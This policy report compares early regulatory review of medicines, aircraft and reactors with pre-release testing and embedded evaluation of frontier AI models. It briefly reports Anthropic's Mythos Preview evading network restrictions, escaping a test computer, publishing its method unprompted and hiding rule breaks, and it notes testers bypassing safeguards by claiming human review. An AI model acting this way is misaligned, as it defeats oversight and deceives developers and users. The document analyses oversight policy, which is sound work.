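
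O'Reilly thought people were naturally reluctant to go back on specific advice they had given, and that the public might suspect bias in any case, though she did not claim to have found a biased decision. She asked the EMA to separate advisers from assessors as far as possible, to ensure that at least one of the two lead assessors had played no prominent part in the earlier advice, and to explain any exception publicly. She also wanted it to publish a log of the early contact, with the experts' names, alongside its assessment of the medicine.

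Mezher's *EMA to Implement Ombudsman's Recommendations on Avoiding Bias* (2019) reported that the EMA agreed to most of this in November 2019. The agency promised to record who had given advice, consider this when choosing lead assessors, and publish a log naming the coordinators, though it could still make exceptions for rare expertise when choosing assessors. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman inquiry strengthens transparency and objectivity of EMA's assessment of new medicines* (2019), the advice becomes public only after the medicine can be sold. This protects companies' secrets during development, but outsiders can't object to the advice while it still matters.

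### When the company's employees do the checking

In the United States, the FAA relies on companies even more directly. It can authorise a manufacturer to run a unit whose members make certification findings on the agency's behalf. Boeing has had one of these units since 2009. Previously, the FAA itself appointed many of the people who did this work. The unit's members are Boeing employees who apply FAA rules to Boeing's designs, and they helped certify the 737 MAX, including MCAS.

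The FAA has good practical reasons to delegate. It could not check every part of an airliner with its own staff, and a Boeing engineer may know more about a wing than anyone at the agency. But Boeing pays these engineers and decides whether to promote them. If one of them refuses to sign off on a test, she may delay her employer's aircraft.

In 2021, the transportation department's inspector general concluded that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure its members were adequately independent. The House transportation committee had earlier obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the unit members who responded perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey recorded perceptions, so it does not show how often pressure changed a finding, but employees who are afraid to report problems are poor substitutes for independent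 reviewers.

The 2020 aircraft certification law gave the FAA more control over who may serve in these units and prohibited companies from interfering with their work. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had left less room for interference, but that managers could still retaliate, especially through pay and furlough decisions. Companies sometimes suggest delegation as an alternative when an agency has too few staff to offer early engagement. Delegation would remove the queue, but reviews would be somewhat less independent.

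### Pioneers, followers and experienced firms

The first company to seek approval for a new type of medical device seems to be at a disadvantage. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2016) found that the first device of its type spent 34 per cent (7.2 months) longer in the approval process than followers did, which implies roughly 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. The data covered 1977 to 2007 and, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015), included 847 approvals of high-risk devices in 249 categories. Stern estimated that a delay of this length was equivalent to at least 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

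Stern found that approval times had little to do with technological novelty. Pioneers seem to have been delayed by procedure, because the FDA did not know how to judge their studies and the companies did not know what data to send. When the agency published guidance for a type of device, later approvals took about 40 per cent less time. The Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* puts the reduction at 6.1 months. That result is based on only nine types of device, and the FDA may have written the guidance just as its reviewers were becoming familiar with them, which could also have shortened approvals.

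Earlier studies found the opposite for drugs, where the first firms had an advantage. This may be because drugs go through broadly similar trials, so a company with a new drug still knows roughly what to file, whereas devices such as heart valves and breast implants need quite different tests from each other.

A pioneer isn't always a newcomer to the industry, though, so the delay Stern found doesn't directly measure the advantage of established firms. Stern came closer in an earlier version of the paper, which reported that the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 per cent lower among pioneers than among the firms that followed them. The cost of going first may have deterred small companies, but they may also have lacked the money to invent a new type of device.

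*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) provides better evidence on cause because it compares types of device that the FDA had deregulated with types that it hadn't. Deregulation led to more and better new technology, with the largest gains among small and inexperienced firms. This suggests that approval costs burden inexperienced firms most. The paper examines lighter rules rather than earlier advice, so it does not show that more meetings would reduce those costs.

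Experience also helps in nuclear reviews. Kairos's Hermes 2 review was much cheaper because the company had already gone through a full review of the first Hermes. A newcomer with an equally safe design would not have had that advantage.

### What early attention costs at the NRC

The NRC does not bill a reactor developer for an introductory public meeting, as long as nobody discusses the design in technical terms or asks for feedback. After that, it bills by the hour. 5,000 hours of early work would cost about $1.7 million at the full rate of $337 an hour, or $770,000 at the reduced rate of $154 for advanced reactors.

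To get this discount, a developer must submit a regulatory engagement plan before it applies for a licence, and the discount covers only work on documents that the plan describes. If the developer submits a topical report without first adding it to the plan, it pays more than twice as much for the review. An experienced licensing manager is unlikely to make this mistake, but a start-up might. For developers that have not yet applied, the reduced rate ends after 30 September 2030.

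The discount also depends on the type of reactor rather than the size of the company. The NRC intends to define "advanced" broadly, so a large corporation with a qualifying design pays the same $154 as a start-up. The discount therefore helps new technology compete with old technology more than it helps small firms compete with large ones.

Since the NRC can't recover all its costs at the lower rate, taxpayers make up some of the difference. The NRC's fiscal 2026 budget request excluded $19.6 million of support costs linked to the reduced rate from the amount it must recover in fees. According to the final fee rule in the Federal Register (2026), the NRC also excludes the cost of early work and reviews for certain site permits when a developer wants to demonstrate an advanced reactor on an Energy Department or critical national security site.

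### When early contact helps newcomers

Early contact helps a newcomer most when it provides knowledge that established firms already have. A large device maker has staff who know what the FDA looks for in a fatigue test. A start-up can get much the same information through a Pre-Submission. The FDA charges no fee for this, and the start-up waits no longer for an answer than a large company would. Preparing the request is still a greater burden for a company of ten people.

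A newcomer also needs employees who can act on the regulator's advice. Oklo did not incorporate the NRC's feedback into its first application, whereas an established firm would probably have recognised which comments it had to address.

Pioneers also pay to teach the regulator, and their competitors can benefit, as may happen with Joby and Archer's air taxis. Stern suggested that device companies work with the FDA very early, before they apply, to help it develop standards or guidance. This would save their followers time, and it would save the pioneer time too if the FDA finished the guidance soon enough. But a large pioneer may push for standards that suit its own product, so other companies and outside experts should be able to comment before the regulator adopts them.

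### Testing the safeguards

Having different people give the advice and assess the application deals most directly with reviewers' attachment to their own advice. The EMA objected that experts are scarce, but in about 90 per cent of its evaluations neither lead assessor had coordinated the advice, so separation must usually be possible there. It could be much harder at the NRC or the FAA, where only a few specialists may understand a new technology.

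Full separation would also waste much of what reviewers learn during early engagement. The EMA's compromise, in which one of the two lead assessors is fresh, seems better. In the earlier model with high carry-over, reviewers complete 54 weeks of useful work before filing and have 46 weeks left afterwards. If a fresh reviewer repeated a quarter of that early work, the work left would rise to about 60 weeks, still well below the 100 weeks needed without an early start.

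Keeping good records costs much less. A complete log of meetings would have shown senior managers that the statisticians had stopped attending, though it would not have settled the dispute over aducanumab. To alert managers in time, the regulator has to write the log itself and keep it up to date during the review. Publication can wait until after approval, as it does with the EMA's log, because companies may stop asking for advice if their competitors can read the log sooner.

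Rotating reviewers is harder to recommend. It would weaken personal ties and perhaps make staff less eager to please a possible future employer. But a new reviewer knows less about the product, so she depends more on the company to explain it. The NRC is already losing too many experienced people to reassign the rest often. A waiting period before a reviewer can join a company whose product she assessed would address the concern about future employers and keep her knowledge available during the review, although it might make recruitment harder.

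Outside reviewers can independently test a company's argument only if they get independent information and are asked about the actual grounds for approval. When the FDA's advisers reviewed aducanumab, they had a briefing document that the company had helped write, and the agency later approved the drug on grounds it had never asked them to consider. An agency could fix both problems by giving internal critics their own section of the briefing document and consulting the committee again if the basis for approval changes. The agency could still overrule the committee, but it should have to explain publicly why.

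Fee relief would do more for newcomers if it depended on a company's size or experience as well as its technology. The NRC could make the first few hundred hours of technical advice free for a company that has never held a licence. Taxpayers would cover the cost, and large firms might set up small subsidiaries to qualify. A newcomer would also still have to pay most of its own expenses, since the NRC's fees are usually small compared with the cost of designing a reactor.

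Giving every company the same right to a meeting is not enough for equal access, because large firms have more products to ask about and learn something about the regulator in each conversation that they can use in the next. The regulator could reduce this advantage by publishing its answers to common questions as general guidance, without the company's name or secrets. Stern's results suggest that this could save later applicants months. When there are too few reviewers to see everyone, the regulator could also reserve some meeting slots for first-time applicants, though an experienced company with a more urgent product would then have to wait.

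## What AI reviewers see before a model is released

In the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, a developer can release a frontier AI model without a regulator's approval. Because the developer files no application, early contact can't shorten a formal review as it might at the NRC or the FDA. Outside reviewers still test many models before release, mostly at the developer's invitation. They have usually received a nearly finished model, often for no more than a week or two. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also started to let a few reviewers examine training.

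### Days and weeks of testing

Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by Michael Chen (miclchen), collects the testing periods disclosed in these cards and in reviewers' own reports. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, did the research and Chen checked only some of it, so entries may contain errors. The last row below comes from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

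Two of the reviewers are government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Apollo Research and SecureBio are private. Apollo studies whether models secretly work against their developers, and SecureBio is a biosecurity group. A dash means these sources give no detail.

| Model | Reviewer | Time disclosed | What the reviewer received |
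|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave | About 2.5 months before launch, inferred from dates | Snapshots from several stages of training |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks of work | A first checkpoint 4 weeks before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI | Less than a week | An early snapshot |
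| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks | A first checkpoint on 4 November |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | A one-week window | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | A one-week window | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | – | Two checkpoints, the first 12 days before launch |
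| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026) | METR | – | The final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, with the model's raw written reasoning |

Chen warns that a reviewer who gets access seven days before launch may have less than seven days to test. Setting up the tests may take some of that time, and the developer needs the results early enough to act on them. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint 28 days before launch and sent preliminary results six days before it.

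A short window also limits what reviewers can try. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most of the serious risks it covers. AISI had less than a sixth of that time for Claude Opus 4.6. METR had access to GPT-5 for about 20 business days before release but did its own work in three weeks. The comparison is rough because developers also run their own tests, often for longer.

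The table is not enough to conclude that testing periods have collapsed since GPT-4o, because the red-teamers in the first row were doing a different job from METR or AISI. Many developers also never disclose how long outsiders had for testing, so the disclosed cases may not be typical.

A reviewer's access can also be good in some respects and poor in others. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could read the model's raw reasoning and test a version that presumably had fewer safeguards, and OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire about risks. However, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post, whereas an FDA reviewer would not need a drug company's permission to publish a finding.

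### What CAISI and AISI can do

In November 2024, CAISI (then called the US AI Safety Institute) and its British counterpart published their first joint pre-release evaluation, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported that the two institutes compared the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development with those of its predecessor and two OpenAI models. They also found ways to get answers that the model's safeguards should have blocked.

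In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in 2024 and since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's AI plan. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

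The agreements described in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) allow government staff to test a model before and after release, work in classified settings and bring in specialists from other agencies. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards, or none. This is useful because a model that refuses to help with hacking may look less capable than it is, and someone may later find a way around the refusals.

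SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) says Anthropic fixed weaknesses revealed by its earlier testing with CAISI. For example, testers could get past the safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request.

But CAISI can't block a release. Its agreements are voluntary, and in May it still had no permanent legal standing. It had also lost a director after four days, when White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. Outsiders may now find it harder to judge CAISI's work, because the administration reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its assessments.

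AISI also depends on developers' cooperation. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports in September that the two companies would not let AISI test new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. A reactor developer that stopped cooperating with the NRC would not get its licence, but an AI developer can refuse AISI's tests and release the model anyway.

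### The voluntary government preview

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a separate review of models that are very good at hacking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the procedure. A small group of national security agencies develops a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government asks developers for up to 30 days of access to a covered model before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

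The order explicitly rules out mandatory licenses or permits, so a developer can legally refuse. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suspects that companies comply because resisting would be worse for them. She is a policy consultant writing an opinion piece, but the export-control case below makes her explanation plausible.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported at the start of August that the White House had finished the framework for these reviews. The White House still had not published it on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

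This secrecy makes it hard for a developer to prepare. The developer has no equivalent of an aircraft maker's agreed certification basis, and it may not know whether its model is covered until after training, let alone what the test contains. De Mooy also points out that nobody has said publicly when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension, or what happens when they run out.

The preview may delay a release by nearly the whole 30 days if the model is ready to sell, but by little if the company still needs a month for its own final tests.

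### GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5

Two events in summer 2026 did not result from this review, though they are easy to mistake for its results. In the first, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 through a two-week gated rollout. De Mooy counts this as part of the informal process that operated while officials were still writing the framework. She says roughly 100 organisations had approved access and notes that nobody has published how they were chosen.

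Most customers therefore got the model about two weeks later than they might have. It's unclear how much of this delay the government's review caused, because OpenAI might have staged the release anyway. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that OpenAI did so with GPT-2 in 2019. No one has published how many hours officials spent on GPT-5.6 or what they found.

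The second event was the suspension of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June, a week after the White House published the order. On 12 June, the commerce secretary told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The directive applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily cut off only some users, so it suspended both models for everyone. The shutdown lasted 19 days.

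The government cited national security and a flaw that allowed users to get around the model's safeguards, though the flaw's seriousness was in dispute. It acted under export-control powers after the release, before the preview framework existed. The 19 days were therefore not a review period, and the case can't show whether a preview would have found the flaw earlier.

The suspension shows that the US government can stop people from using a model even though its reviewers cannot block a release. A company that declines a voluntary preview has to consider that officials could later stop people from using its model. The suspension also hurt customers more than a delayed launch would have, because some had presumably started to rely on the model.

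### What the law requires before release

The EU AI Act gives a regulator the earliest notice. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has used, or will use, 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). Developers can usually estimate this before training begins, so the Commission may be notified long before the model is finished, though the notice will contain little information about how safe the model will be.

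The Code of Practice goes further for the companies that sign it. They write a safety framework that sets out which risks they will test for and how much risk they will accept. They also carry out lighter evaluations at chosen points during development, such as when training passes a certain amount of compute. They then send the Commission's AI Office a model report, normally by the time the model goes on the market, so the regulator mostly reads about the testing after it is done.

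The AI Office can also demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. RUSI contrasts this published legal basis with the classified threshold in the US order. It also notes that developers are reluctant to give the office access because the office is a regulator, and that the Code does not define the "appropriate access" that outside evaluators should get. A developer can launch a model without the office's approval, but the Commission can later ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and can fine the developer for refusing.

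California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, which may cover unreleased models. New York's RAISE Act will impose broadly similar disclosure duties from 1 January 2027. Neither law requires state approval before a model is released or gives officials a set period to test it first.

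### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised "employee-like access" too. At the end of the month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia.

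Embedded evaluators could see much more than a reviewer who tests a finished model for a week. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they can observe models during training, follow the company's decisions about how to build them, and talk to staff. They can also check whether the company is keeping its safety promises.

In October, METR became the first group to get this level of access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears that details of the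 architecture could leak, since evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally share those details after an internal check if the matter is important enough.

Anthropic has divided its evaluators into three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
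| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as in tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier. Anthropic can't veto its findings, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, which the company had already written when the review began.

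Accenture's independence is more doubtful. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Companies also pay for the NRC's reviews, but they can't choose their reviewer as Anthropic can. Anthropic acknowledges in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate.

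### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected training checkpoints, training data and records of changes made during training |
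| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Relevant checkpoints, records of what the model did, and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training runs | The models' internals, which it analyses on its own platform |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests in post-training, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour | Selected released and unreleased models, test results and safety documents |

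Apollo Research and METR both have opportunities to look at training. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that training rewarded a model for undermining its developers' controls, which is hard to detect from the finished model alone. METR can choose what to investigate within the run and revise its experiments as it learns more.

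The scope is narrow, however. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged agreeing to less. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes only a six-week visit, though the two sides hope for a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but it will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it more like a contractor than an outside check.

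Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

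OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

The limits on conversations matter because staff can tell outsiders about problems that nobody wrote down. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

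Employees may also be afraid to talk to assessors. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them said they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they say.

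### How far back each arrangement reaches

Before these pledges, METR had already examined models that companies were using internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models during a set period, so METR could study them without waiting for a launch, though they had already been trained.

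| Arrangement | Earliest stage an outsider sees | Required by law? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | An unreleased model, for about a week in the two disclosed cases | No |
| AISI testing | An unreleased model, for 3 to 8 days in recent disclosed cases | No |
| Executive order preview | A model up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Notice that a model is coming, possibly before training ends, then a report around release | The notice is; signing the Code is not |
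| California's disclosure law | Summaries of risk from internal use, then a report at release | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | Training, through access like that of the company's risk teams | No |
| Apollo, METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | Selected checkpoints or training runs | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Tests of post-trained models | No |

The arrangements that involve evaluators earliest in training are therefore voluntary, and none of their published terms lets evaluators stop a release. The EU has the strongest legal powers, but before release it mainly learns that a large model exists. Officials in the US and the UK usually get access to the model itself, but only when the developer has little time left to change it.

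Reviewers can also see evidence from training without reviewing a model early. Long after the company has released a model, Apollo can still ask whether training encouraged bad behaviour. To save time before the next launch, reviewers would have to study the new model while it was still in training, then check which findings still applied to the release candidate, the version the company intends to release. How well results from training checkpoints predict that version's behaviour is a separate technical question.

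METR's placement at Anthropic comes closest to this, because embedded evaluators are supposed to follow both training and the decisions behind it. But METR has only six people there. The French medicines agency alone assigned at least 17 assessors to the rolling review of one COVID-19 vaccine, and the vaccine, unlike a model in training, did not change during the review.

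## What training plans and intermediate checkpoints can establish

A developer keeps changing a frontier model until release, and often afterwards. In pre-training, the long initial run, the model learns to predict text and other data. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning on practice tasks in simulated settings called environments. The developer then adds safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests, connects the model to tools such as a web browser, and decides who may use it. A reviewer could make findings at each stage, but later work may make them obsolete.

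| Stage | What a reviewer could examine | What it could establish | What would make it obsolete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Compute, data, environments, security, test methods and stopping rules | Whether the developer is ready for the model it expects | A larger run, new data or a new training method |
| Pre-training | Checkpoints and the record of scores so far | A minimum level of skill, and whether the forecast is on course | More training of any kind |
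| Post-training | Checkpoints, environments and transcripts of the model's work in them | What the model can do as an assistant, and any unwanted behaviour | More reinforcement learning, or training aimed at the unwanted behaviour |
| Safeguards | Filters, refusals and monitoring, while testers attack them | Whether known attacks get through | A new attack, a changed filter or a more capable model |
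| Tools and deployment settings | The model with its real tools, permissions and users | The risk of the product that people will use | A new tool, longer sessions or wider access |

### Before training starts

Much of a training plan covers things the developer controls. A reviewer could approve those parts early, similar to how the NRC approves a method in a topical report. Suppose a developer plans to run 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That comes to about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the reviewer can compare the figure with the chips the developer has booked. If the developer then trains for 180 days, the run uses twice as many operations and the reviewer has to review it again.

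The reviewer can also check the data plan, for example to see whether the developer will remove detailed material on dangerous viruses. This establishes what the model will be trained on, but the model may still work out some of the missing material from the rest.

Reinforcement-learning environments probably deserve the closest look, because a model that earns rewards by cheating may learn to cheat elsewhere. During training, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a limited group of partners in April 2026, sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that gave it a short cut. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) puts attempts at about 0.05 per cent of training episodes and successes at 0.01 per cent. A reviewer who had inspected the network settings beforehand might have found the gap. But developers can add environments throughout training, and each new one would need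 its own check.

Security is another subject for early review, since a thief could copy the model during training. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to meet higher safety and security standards first. It had fixed more than 18,000 security issues and was assessing major algorithmic advances for safety before using them in training. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

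These are sensible things to check before training, although Anthropic was checking its own work. The postponement of at least six weeks also shows that early review can hold up training, which may delay the launch just as a review at the end would.

The developer and reviewer can also agree on test methods before the model exists. They could settle which simulated networks the model will attack, how many attempts it gets and what score would count as dangerous. This is close to an agreed means of compliance for an aircraft.

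Developers can also set stopping rules early. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 companies' policies and found that eight included conditions for halting development. Some left a lot to the company's judgement, such as Microsoft's promise to pause if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Rules about when to retest were sometimes more exact. Anthropic's policy at the time required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which also counts gains from better algorithms, or after six months of improvements in drawing out a model's abilities. A reviewer can approve such a rule before anyone knows the results, when the developer has less to lose by accepting it.

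OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, partly because each new level of ability brings unforeseen complications.

A reviewer of a training plan can check how the developer predicted the model's capabilities and whether the developer is prepared for a model that turns out more capable than predicted. But approving the prediction wouldn't make it more likely to be right.

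### What a checkpoint can show

A capability test might have a checkpoint try to break into a simulated company network. If the checkpoint succeeds, the reviewer knows that this version can do so under those conditions. The reviewer learns much less from a failure, because the model may have the skill but have refused, run out of time or needed a tool that a real attacker would have given it.

Testers therefore use elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. They can train a copy not to refuse, write better instructions or let the model work for longer, which uses more tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its main suite so that it could compare scores over time, and acknowledged that this understated what the models could do.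 It allowed up to 100 million tokens in its larger network simulations, and thought performance would probably improve further with more. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

A pre-training checkpoint needs even more elicitation, because it has not yet learned to follow instructions well. The reviewer could give a copy some basic post-training, but this would be a rough substitute for the developer's own.

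Scores can also differ between neighbouring checkpoints for no important reason. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared two ways of starting a training run. On a grammar test, their scores typically differed by a few points, less than the variation among checkpoints within a single run, so the researchers averaged scores over several checkpoints. A reviewer who wants to detect a small change would have to do the same, which takes more time and access.

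Behavioural tests examine what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users. In February 2026, Anthropic tried a 24-hour version of these tests on an early Mythos Preview checkpoint, before most staff could use the model in tools that act on their own. A team ran about a dozen sets of tests. They replayed a week of real internal coding requests and tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that determine how it works. They found no evidence of coherent hidden goals, and the company released the model to its staff.

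Staff found the worst behaviour later, while using and testing the model. A simulated user told one early version to break out of a secure test computer. It did, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being told to. In rare cases, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide that they had.

Anthropic explained that this behaviour was rare and that its automated testers were poor at imitating the long sessions in which it appeared. Few people had access during the 24 hours, so they also tried fewer kinds of work. More time and more testers would probably have helped, which is a good reason to start behavioural review early.

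Anthropic had seen a hint of the problem in training transcripts. In about 0.2 per cent of the episodes it reviewed, the model had gained extra access to its environment after something blocked it. The company was concerned but could not tell whether the model would do anything similar in real use.

Training records can also support findings that remain valid as training continues. For example, Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI might find no sign that the first two months of a run rewarded a model for undermining its developers' controls. Later training could add such a reward, but the finding would still hold for those two months.

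### Safeguards, tools and deployment settings

Developers protect a model differently at each stage of development and release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes closed computer environments for research, close monitoring for internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse after public release. A reviewer who approves the research environment has therefore learned little about the safeguards that will apply after public release.

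The developer could test those filters on an older model while the new one is still in training, and the reviewer could start attacking them then. But the reviewer would have to repeat at least some of the attacks on the release candidate, because a more capable model might phrase dangerous information in ways the filters miss.

Simple tests can also make safeguards look better than they are. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real situations. A model might refuse a dangerous question at first, then answer it after the user rephrases it several times.

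Tools and permissions can change the risk even when the model stays the same. In tests that isolated the model's own decisions, every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used seemed to pose less risk than Claude Opus 4.6. Yet Anthropic thought Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. It was more capable, so its rare mistakes could do more damage, and people let it work with less supervision. To judge the risk, a reviewer has to know which files the model can change, whether it can reach the internet and how often a person will check its work.

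### Forecasting later ability

Researchers have had more success forecasting how well a larger model will predict text than how well it will do on useful tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes forecasts of task performance as substantially noisier and less reliable. It also notes that post-training can change performance a great deal without more pre-training compute.

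Earlier checkpoints help predict a model's test scores. *Meta Models* (2026) describes a system trained on 680 runs to predict these scores from training histories, then tested on 100 runs of larger models, with 750 million or 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). When the system used checkpoints from throughout earlier runs, instead of only near the end, its average error on the larger models fell by 35 per cent, from 2.51 percentage points to 1.62.

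The overall error was less than two points, but it rose from about 0.8 points for the 750-million-parameter models to 2.5 for the 1-billion-parameter models, roughly tripling as the models grew by a third. These models are also very small by current standards, so the experiment can't show how large the error would be for frontier models.

The results of post-training are harder to predict from the starting model. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tried to forecast which problems a model would get better at solving. A checkpoint from a different post-training run on the same base model predicted the gains better than any measurement of the base model itself. Even so, the median correlation between such checkpoints was only 0.50 for one base model and 0.33 for the other, so the gains in one run explained about a quarter of the variation in another for the first model and about a tenth for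 the second. A reviewer of a new frontier model may not have such a checkpoint, because nobody has post-trained that base model before.

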